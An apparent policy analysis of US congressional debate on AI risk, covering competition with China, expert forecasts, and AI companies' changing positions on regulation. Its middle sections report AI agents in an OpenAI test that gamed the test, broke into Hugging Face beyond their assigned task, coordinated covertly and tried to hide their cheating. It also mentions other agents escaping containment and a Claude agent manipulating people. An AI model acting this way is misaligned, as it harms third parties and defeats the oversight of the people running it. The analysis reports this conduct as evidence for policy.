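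All eleven Democrats on the select committee urged Trump that day to make AI a central topic of the meeting. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had argued that researchers working on AI control needed more time rather than more money or chips, and that the two governments could provide it by "pacing the frontier". Some Republicans were also open to talks. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor in May that he supported dialogue towards "some kind of international agreement".

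### The size of the lead

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The argument against limits depends heavily on that number.

If American developers are eight months ahead and China keeps its present pace, a six-month halt to all American progress would cut the lead to two months, and a twelve-month halt would put China four months ahead. In the same scenario, China would catch up in about 15 months if the United States cut its pace to 45% of today's. Kokotajlo's limit on research computing might slow American progress to roughly that pace under one of the assumptions discussed earlier.

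These figures are probably too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely on copying. Mahnken called China a "fast follower". John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chairman, said the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers can catch up by copying, but they can't move past the frontier that way. If the pace of Chinese progress halved once there was nothing left to copy, China would be two months ahead after the twelve-month halt instead of four.

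A safety test before release delays American companies much less than a halt would. If they have to wait three weeks for each model's test results while research continues, their products reach customers three weeks late, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. OpenAI waited more than six months to release GPT-4, and no Chinese company overtook it in that time. Ernst's objection is therefore a serious argument against a long pause that applies only to America, but a weak one against short tests.

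#### Chips

Beall told the House committee that America could also protect its lead by slowing China, because what mattered was the difference between the two countries' speeds. A 2026 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still couldn't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it needed. As a result, its developers had weaker chips, depended on foreign cloud computing and produced less capable models.

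China has other strengths. Torres said it added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, against just over 50 in the United States. Chhabra (2025) warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Communist Party knew where it was behind and was mobilising vast resources to catch up.

China also has ways around chip controls. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. He pointed out that Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips through the cloud or download models that American companies had published. He recommended the Remote Access Security Act, a bill from the previous Congress that would block China from using restricted chips through cloud services. He said published models were the harder problem because someone would have to decide when a model is too capable to publish safely.

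Chip controls have supporters in both parties. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that they were important to preserving America's advantages. *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) reports that several Republicans at the same hearing warned that restricting American companies too aggressively could help Chinese ones. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that America was sending millions more chips to China. If the third premise is right, those sales are harder to defend than a three-week safety test, because they help China catch up without making anyone safer.

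### What China says it wants

Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful tool, rather than aiming for artificial general intelligence, and were investing in everything from chips to applications. This suggests that the two governments may have different goals. But those goals can change, and a Chinese company might build a very dangerous system while pursuing a more modest national plan.

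Mahnken's suspicion that China had no debate about the risks looked wrong by late 2026. Chinese researchers had discussed the risks on Sanders's panel in April. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, complained that the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's threats, including existential ones, Responsible Statecraft reported. In September, PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns* (2026) described safety worries in both countries. But each country saw the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

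Shared worries make an agreement more plausible, but they don't by themselves stop anyone from training a model. China's existing rules show that it will burden its own developers when the Party cares enough about a subject. Clark said in 2025 that DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with Party doctrine and did little else for safety. If China begins to enforce rules against loss of control as firmly as its political rules, the second premise will become much weaker.

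The United States and China have made some diplomatic progress on AI. Before the September meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Viviani 2026, *US pitches new AI alert system to China*). By November they were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel, which Brookings discusses in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

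An emergency channel could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't slow either country's research. American negotiators also have no binding US limit to offer in exchange for a Chinese one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Trump administration's approach to AI as voluntary and focused on adoption.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The first premise is the easiest to check. Companies could report how many weeks each safety requirement adds to a release, and how many staff and chips it takes away from research. Independent examiners would need to confirm the figures, since a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to exaggerate them. If testing takes three weeks and uses 1% of a company's computing power, Clark is right about testing, however much a pause would slow the company.

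To test the second premise, examiners could run the same private tests on the best American and Chinese models every few months and express the gap in months of progress. If the gap widened whenever the United States tightened its chip controls, that would suggest the United States had some control over China's pace. A Chinese law requiring developers to stop training when a model failed a safety test would be strong evidence against Ernst, provided the government enforced it on China's leading companies.

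An agreement also depends on whether inspectors could detect a large secret training run. Governments could test this without pausing AI development, by hiding practice runs in their own data centres for inspectors to find. If the inspectors nearly always found them, Matheny's "close to impossible" would no longer be a good reason to reject a deal.

The third premise is harder to test before it matters. If automated AI research lets the leader pull further ahead every month, being first will be worth much more than it is now. If rivals keep catching up within months, Torres's comparison with the Manhattan Project will look exaggerated. But a growing lead would only help if the leader could control what it built, and a country might not find out that it couldn't until it had won the race. David Krueger and others on Sanders's panel thought that racing China to superintelligence was suicidal,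 according to Responsible Statecraft.

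## Is loss of control a real danger? What witnesses predicted and what has happened

A lead in AI is worth much less to a country that can't control the AI it builds. Since 2023, witnesses have told senators how soon people might lose control of AI, and some gave dates. Only one of those dates has passed, but Congress has had a real case to debate since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in.

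### Seven forecasts

Amodei, Bengio and Russell made their forecasts in July 2023, in testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee later printed. Dally took a much calmer view that September (*Testimony of Bill Dally*, 2023). A year later, Saunders warned the same subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Hobbhahn (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026) and Kokotajlo described progress towards automated AI research.

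| Witness | Claim | Hedge | Date to check | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | In two to three years, AI could supply every missing step for large biological attacks | A "substantial risk", if trends continued | July 2026 | Risk borne out, full ability unproven |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI could come "within a few years or decades" | A very wide range | July 2028, for his five-year case | Open |
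| Russell, July 2023 | Many researchers see AGI "on the horizon" | Language models are only a piece of the puzzle | None | Open |
| Dally, September 2023 | Uncontrollable AGI is science fiction | He didn't mean autonomous systems in general | None | Open, but his reasoning has held up badly |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI could come in as little as three years | "Plausible", with significant gaps to close | September 2027 at the earliest | Open |
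| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Laboratories could build fully automated AI researchers within two years | "Could" | September 2028 | Open |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | A personal guess | December 2028 | Open |

### AI and biological weapons

Amodei told senators that 2023 models could already fill in some steps of weapons production that textbooks and Google leave out, though "incompletely and unreliably". His forecast was about what later models would be able to do, so the lack of any publicly known AI-assisted mass attack isn't evidence against it.

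The evidence since then has mostly moved toward what Amodei predicted. Fourteen months after he testified, Saunders said a new OpenAI system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. Amodei's main worry was that AI would let many more people, not just experts, carry out attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with only basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, two years after Amodei testified, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

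A developer that can't rule out a danger is no longer reassured by its test results, but it hasn't shown that the danger is real. Researchers can't settle the question by asking novices to make a weapon, so they have to test parts of the process with harmless substitutes and guess about the rest.

Amodei also runs the company that made the first of these decisions, so that decision only weakly confirms his forecast. OpenAI's decision is better evidence, since OpenAI had no reason to make a competitor's chief executive look right. His forecast of the risk was good because both companies, which are rivals, acted on the risk within the period he named.

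People tend to drop the hedges when they repeat someone else's forecast. Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal said that a number of the witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years", and that it might be shorter.

### Human-level AI

Almost nothing before the 2040s could contradict Bengio's prediction of a "few years or decades", but the five-year case that worried him can be checked in July 2028. Russell was even less specific, saying that researchers didn't yet know the shape of the language-model piece of the puzzle or how it fitted in.

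Saunders told the subcommittee that AGI was plausible in as little as three years, TechTarget reported. He quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," whereas Russell meant machines that match or exceed people in every relevant dimension. A system might do most paid work better than people and still not meet Russell's definition, so anyone scoring these forecasts in 2027 or 2028 needs to choose a definition first.

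Progress by late 2026 was very fast but uneven. Hobbhahn cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had produced a machine-verified resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow that few mathematicians could have hoped to resolve. This result makes Bengio's short timeline look much more likely than it did in 2023, though neither definition of AGI is about mathematics alone.

Saunders had also warned that AGI could cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Less than two years later, AI agents that fell short of AGI carried out a smaller attack of this kind. He may have been too cautious in tying the danger to AGI.

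### Dally and science fiction

William Dally of Nvidia argued to senators that AI is software, limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, and that people will always decide how much power to give it.

Blumenthal asked Dally how to make sure the fears stayed fictional. According to Tiber Creek Group (2023), a lobbying firm that summarised the hearing, Dally replied that he meant only uncontrollable AGI, not autonomous systems more broadly. He wanted to keep AI under control by involving people in every critical application and closely monitoring what goes into a system.

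His claim is still literally true, because no one has yet lost control of an AGI, at least by Russell's definition. His reasoning has held up less well, since OpenAI's agents took power over Hugging Face's computers without anyone at OpenAI deciding to give it to them. His safeguard might not have helped much either, because it depends on people recognising a critical application in advance, and an internal test doesn't look like one until the agents get out.

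Russell's written testimony had already given Blumenthal a reply to this sort of confidence. It described how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. The story is a fair reason not to rule things out because they sound fantastic, but it doesn't help predict which of them will happen, since Rutherford would have been right to dismiss many others.

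Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still making a similar argument in 2026. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports that he urged policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears dictate policy and called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense".

### Automated AI research

Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo roughly agree on timing, but only Kokotajlo gave a probability, which was 50%. Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires the outcomes of many forecasts, so if companies still need human researchers in January 2029, that alone won't show he was wrong.

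In early 2025, Hobbhahn and three colleagues predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. Meserole (2026) testified to Congress in June that the forecast was largely right and that the newest models' abilities were in line with long-term trends. Still, a score on a fixed test is much easier to predict than the date when AI can choose and answer its own research questions.

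Hobbhahn's evidence of progress came mainly from Anthropic's figures. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, so the speedup doubled about every 2.7 months. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

These numbers are striking, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in selling the model. But they don't mean that research has become 52 times faster. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times.

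Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks that need a person. Those tasks may be the hardest to automate, which is a good reason to doubt any date based on extending the 26% in a straight line. It also means Congress could see only modest acceleration for years and then a very large one within months. Neither forecast has been settled, though the trend so far supports both.

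### What happened at Hugging Face

Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Liu reported that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the test's answers.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the agents to work independently. But one of them created the board and later passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating. Painter described the break-in as only an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal".

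By Painter's figures, 12% of the agents joined the board and 7% attacked Hugging Face. Axios reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which would make both shares smaller. With either source's numbers, most agents did not take part. This is only mildly reassuring, because some may never have found the board.

The public at first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on August 5. Three weeks later it published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis the same day. METR and Redwood Research put the number of attackers at about 700, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

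Even the longer report covers only July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI set, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue "swarms" and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on site. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

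Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. If so, senators had to take much on trust, including whether the other swarms were more or less serious than this one.

Kokotajlo's testimony should worry members who favour compulsory testing. He said that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task but went ahead anyway, and that they had apparently received some alignment training and reasonable-looking scores on tests of it. A law requiring developers to run those tests might not have stopped these models.

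Hobbhahn wrote that concerns about "scheming", his term for deliberate deception by a model, had once been "confined to thought experiments". After July, senators could ask about a specific case in which the company, the week and the victim were known.

### A security failure or a loss of control?

A sceptic can accept all of Painter's figures and still see an ordinary failure by one company. OpenAI told its agents to practise hacking. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, and a research prototype was mainly responsible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company then failed to contain the agents or monitor them closely enough. The agents were trying to get a better test score, which is far from trying to take over the world. On this view, OpenAI's managers are to blame, just as a factory's managers are when its chemicals leak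 into a river.

On this reading, the remedy is better containment and closer monitoring, and companies already know a lot about both. This reading would also fit what some sceptics had told legislators earlier. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) described AI as a useful general-purpose technology with "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

The weakest part of this reading is its claim about "one company." Anthropic reported similar incidents of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In one case, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. The Institute for Security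 and Technology, a think tank, placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

The comparison with chemicals also fails in an important way, because an AI agent, unlike a chemical, can search for gaps in its containment, get other agents to help, and hide the escape afterwards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

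"Security failure" and "loss of control" can describe the same event. The Hugging Face agents clearly acted against people's intentions, but they went unstopped mainly because nobody noticed, and only for a while. The August article *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. It is fair to call that a temporary loss of control, which is very different from the permanent loss that Russell and Bengio feared.

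This fits METR's assessment, earlier in 2026, of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, reports that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them robust against serious security measures.

The incident is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were not better than the best humans at everything. It took hundreds of them several days to attack one company, and their attempt at concealment failed. That failure is less reassuring than it seems, because people only find out about the attempts that fail.

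The incident supports one step in Russell's argument, that even a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to cause trouble. The agents had a mundane goal, and they still broke into another company and tried to cover their tracks. Russell's final step, that people can't count on stopping a machine more capable than themselves, remains untested because the July 2026 agents weren't capable enough.

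Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said people might not be so lucky next time. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that the attack was a major warning shot and thought it "might be the last one we get". This is a personal judgement, but the investigator had studied the agents' behaviour closely and was still surprised.

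Better records would help to show who is right. The rate of serious incidents per agent would be more useful than the total, because companies run more agents every month. If 10,000 agents cause 10 serious incidents one year and 40,000 cause 20 the next, the total has doubled but the rate has halved. A rate that keeps falling as models improve would strengthen the sceptics' case for ordinary security work. If the rate rises, or if each escape takes longer to discover, companies are getting worse at controlling their agents. Outsiders can't calculate the rate or the discovery time unless companies report their incidents and say how many agents they run.

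### How members' worries changed

At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control held their attention. He took the danger seriously himself, saying the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". But his first question to the witnesses was about threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was also particularly interested in elections. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI and acted as governments.

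These priorities were reasonable in 2023, because AI could already produce convincing fake voices, while loss of control was still a prediction. By June 2025, members of the House China committee were asking about superintelligence, but they too were mostly discussing events that hadn't happened.

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Early on, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised a panellist's automated factories as the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen. Other members brought up sensitive government data, fake pornography, energy use and military systems that might refuse to kill, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Several were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because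 it appeared able to get past conventional cybersecurity.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

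Only some of the worry at the hearing was about losing control of machines. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place before "the house is on fire" ten years later. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on members' constituents.

The Hugging Face break-in happened three months later. The week after OpenAI disclosed it, Cantwell called it "an unprecedented security incident" at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications. She treated it as a matter of national security and wanted federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to lead the testing of frontier models.

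The strongest alarm followed a September 8 social media post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and several current Anthropic employees backed him up. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had asked Beall for a red line the year before, was calmer and said "we need AI to flourish".

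Coxon gave up his equity to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't show how likely the danger is. Anthropic's staff can see models that outsiders can't, so their opinions deserve some weight, but much less than an investigator's report on what agents have done. Yet the post seems to have frightened more members in three days than the 91-page analysis had in two weeks.

Many members were unmoved. One Democratic ranking member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

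Hawley took a position between the two when he opened his hearing on September 30. LaCasse reported that he said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction, but was deeply concerned about the growing number of cyberattacks by AI agents, including attacks on US government agencies.

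## Can AI companies' support for regulation be relied on?

Many of the people who have warned Congress about AI build it or used to. Some of their companies have asked for rules, and members of both parties have wondered whether the companies mean it. Sincerity doesn't determine whether the rules would help the public, because an executive who fears AI can still ask for a rule that mainly hurts competitors, and a cynical one can ask for a rule that works well.

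### Altman's changing position

On May 16, 2023, Altman proposed an agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*). Such a license is a form of prior approval.

OpenAI's message had changed well before he next testified. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the company proposed a voluntary federal framework and asked the government to preempt state AI laws. At the time, 741 state AI bills were pending. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a similar change across the top AI companies, from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China.

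Cruz opened the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of May 8, 2025, by complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. He later asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval, like the EU's, would be to winning the AI race. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the official transcript.

Altman's explanation had little to do with approving models. He said America would fall behind if it had uncompetitive rules on training data, or couldn't build data centres and make chips. He gave a more relevant reason when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said users there got OpenAI's new models late because of a long process before release. Such delays are a real drawback of prior approval, though he didn't say whether the process had ever caught anything dangerous.

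Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No," Altman said. "I think some policy is good." But he said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far." He told Klobuchar that risk-based regulation made sense, and told Cruz he was "nervous about standards being set too early."

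These answers are compatible, because someone can oppose a heavy-handed approval system and still want a light one. But Altman didn't propose a licence again, even though Schatz had given him a good opportunity to.

In 2023 Altman told Senator Hirono that the proposed licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. By that reasoning, the licence had become more urgent by the 2025 hearing, when his written statement said OpenAI was confident of reaching that milestone during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

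Altman went to Washington again in June 2026 and told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval for models, Stanciuc reported. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

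### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

Lehane wanted common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. If a model breached another organisation's security and accessed its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

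The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI said it already met this proposal's central requirements. For example, Lehane wrote that the company monitored all of Astra's activity, including its written reasoning.

It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the law to stop a model that failed a test. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's post describes such a gate only as a safeguard that OpenAI had adopted for Astra. A gate run by OpenAI would be an internal procedure, while one run by a government agency would be close to the prior approval that Altman had opposed.

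A law that only required what OpenAI already did would still be useful, because it would stop OpenAI from dropping safeguards when money was tight and would bind competitors that had never adopted them. But OpenAI's support for such a law is weak evidence that it would accept a rule that cost it a lot.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, all of which the legislature had already passed. Stanciuc reports that the governor had signed two of them the day before. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, although it had recently signalled support for the one on children and chatbots. The Next Web noted that a political spending group funded by OpenAI's president was campaigning against state regulation while the company was asking Congress for national rules.

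OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety in return for federal rules. thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, summarises its plan to base those rules on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and have the federal government's AI testing centre enforce them. thezvi, who had been scathing about Altman's 2025 testimony, thought this could be a good deal if the details were right.

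The most important detail is whether federal rules could get stricter as models improve. If Congress copied the state laws of 2026 and barred states from going further, OpenAI would get lasting protection from tougher rules in exchange for duties it already had. Lehane wrote that common rules should not be frozen in place. To ensure that, Congress would have to let an agency tighten the requirements without a new act.

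### Microsoft and Anthropic

| Company | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | A licensing agency for the most capable models |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Some policy is good, but heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Compulsory national rules for the leading laboratories |
| Microsoft | September 2023 | Licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, from an independent agency |
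| Microsoft | May 2025 | No approval requirements, including in state laws |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Compulsory safety tests before public release |
| Anthropic | June 2025 | Too early to require outside verification, so agree on the tests first |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Sceptical of Senate talks that might let the industry police itself |

Microsoft's position changed about as much as OpenAI's between 2023 and 2025. Brad Smith praised the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework in 2023. In May 2025, he agreed with Altman's answer of "disastrous" and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements".

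Anthropic's change was smaller. In his 2025 answer to Khanna, Clark put off the compulsory tests that Amodei had asked for two years earlier, but didn't reject them. Anthropic also disagreed with OpenAI over the Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations in September 2026. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought the talks might result in self-policing.

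Both companies could truthfully tell a senator that they supported regulation, so it is more useful to ask which bill they support and whether they would still support it without preemption. OpenAI has partly answered this by endorsing a plan to make companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

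### The argument about regulatory capture

In 2023, Marcus worried that rules would shut out small firms, and Hawley worried that the industry would end up controlling any new agency. By September 2026, several House Republicans suspected the companies' warnings were part of the strategy.

Altman and Amodei had both said that month that AI development should slow down. Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, said he was very sceptical of big businesses that want to "leverage big government to suppress competition". Troy Downing of Montana, who founded an online calendar company, pointed out that any executive predicting doom could stop work in their own company, and concluded that "there's something else going on there". The two lawmakers made these comments in interviews collected in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026), not at a hearing.

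To illustrate Knott's concern, suppose a new law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. Larkfield would spend 0.2% of its $10 billion revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Larkfield might therefore lobby for the law even if the law did nothing for safety.

OpenAI's main reply is that the rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier. This answers most of Knott's point. The start-up would pay nothing until it approached the frontier. By then it might be spending $500 million to train a model, and $20 million would add 4% to that. The cost could still deter a few challengers, but far fewer than the price of chips would.

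Lehane also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories currently write their own rules. He is right that they do, but this doesn't answer Hawley's objection. An agency that regulates five companies and recruits its experts from them would be unusually easy to capture. Exempting small firms doesn't reduce that risk, and may increase it by excluding the companies most likely to complain.

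In this objection, Downing overlooks how competition works. Suppose Larkfield and its rival Norwick each make $10 billion a year while racing to build better models. If both slow down, each makes $9 billion and the danger falls. If Larkfield slows down alone, it makes $4 billion and Norwick carries on as before. Larkfield's managers could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and still want a law that slows both companies.

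Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop when it couldn't adequately safeguard a system, and that it had done so before. But OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are inadequate, and an insincere company would make the same statement.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to want a federal law. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might prefer one predictable set of rules to dozens of state laws. This motive doesn't make the rules bad, and not every Republican thought the warnings were a trick. Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House AI task force, said that "the sooner we can act, the better" and mentioned the danger of a "Chernobyl moment".

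### Good reasons to change position

It would be odd to hold OpenAI's change of position in 2026 against it simply because it was a change. A company that kept the same view of AI policy from 2023 to 2026 would have been ignoring a lot of evidence. Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities", and also cited signs that AI was speeding up AI research. Outsiders can check much of this, and OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months before.

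The evidence doesn't explain the change in 2025 nearly as well. Models had become more capable since 2023, and OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence sooner. Altman did have two more years' experience of European rules, which may have persuaded him that approval systems are slow. But Smith and the wider industry moved in the same direction at about the same time, shortly after an election that brought in a president and a committee chair who opposed such rules. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* similarly guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

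If that guess is right, the companies' support could fade again when the politics change. This is a reason for Congress to write the duties into law while the companies are asking for them, because the law would still bind them if they stopped supporting it.

### Can Kokotajlo's test be measured?

Kokotajlo proposed judging a promised slowdown by whether progress towards automated AI research falls below its earlier trend. He said this would distinguish a real slowdown from "regulatory capture or safetywashing" (a pretence of safety). He also said the companies hadn't meaningfully slowed down yet.

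Some of the numbers exist, such as the Anthropic figures that Hobbhahn cited on how much Claude speeds up training code. If the speedup kept growing at the pace of the year to April 2026, it would rise from 52 times to about 400 times by December. If an examiner measured 150 times instead, growth would have slowed since April, with a doubling time of more than 5 months rather than 2.7.

But the curve might flatten even if nobody had slowed down. Code can only get so fast, so the gains must eventually run out. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads can't exceed 100%, and it was 26% in September, so it can't quadruple. A chip shortage or a run of bad luck in the lab would also flatten the curve. And because these are Anthropic's own figures, the company could choose a flattering task or stop publishing.

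The test would be better if independent examiners took several measures. They could give each company's best internal model the same set of private research tasks every three months, and check what share of its computing power the company uses for research. If that share fell sharply and progress on the tasks slowed soon afterwards, a deliberate slowdown would be the most likely explanation.

OpenAI has asked for part of this. Lehane wanted governments to develop common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and a member of Congress could act on that request. Until those measures exist, the test can expose a company that claims to have slowed down while its results keep accelerating, but it can't prove that a slowdown was deliberate.

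### Who turns up to answer questions

OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on September 9, 2026. Three weeks later, Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing, so senators couldn't ask him whether he would now accept the kind of approval system he had called disastrous. His refusal makes OpenAI's support for democratic oversight harder to trust, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Any company facing legal claims over a break-in has an ordinary reason to keep its chief executive from discussing it in public.

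Altman was still willing to talk to politicians in private. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman met Speaker Johnson in June and was due to meet Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in late July. Meetings like these produce no transcript, so a chief executive can emphasize different things to each politician without anyone comparing the answers.

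On August 10, Casar and other House Democrats demanded public hearings where the chief executives would explain under oath what had caused the summer's security incidents, whether their companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They appealed to Johnson, who had called his own meeting with Altman very good and productive. In September he was still talking about a "partnership" with AI companies.

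Altman and Amodei also planned to miss an Australian Senate inquiry that month, although Anthropic asked for another date (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). By contrast, Jensen Huang of Nvidia took senators' questions about chip smuggling and export controls in public on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

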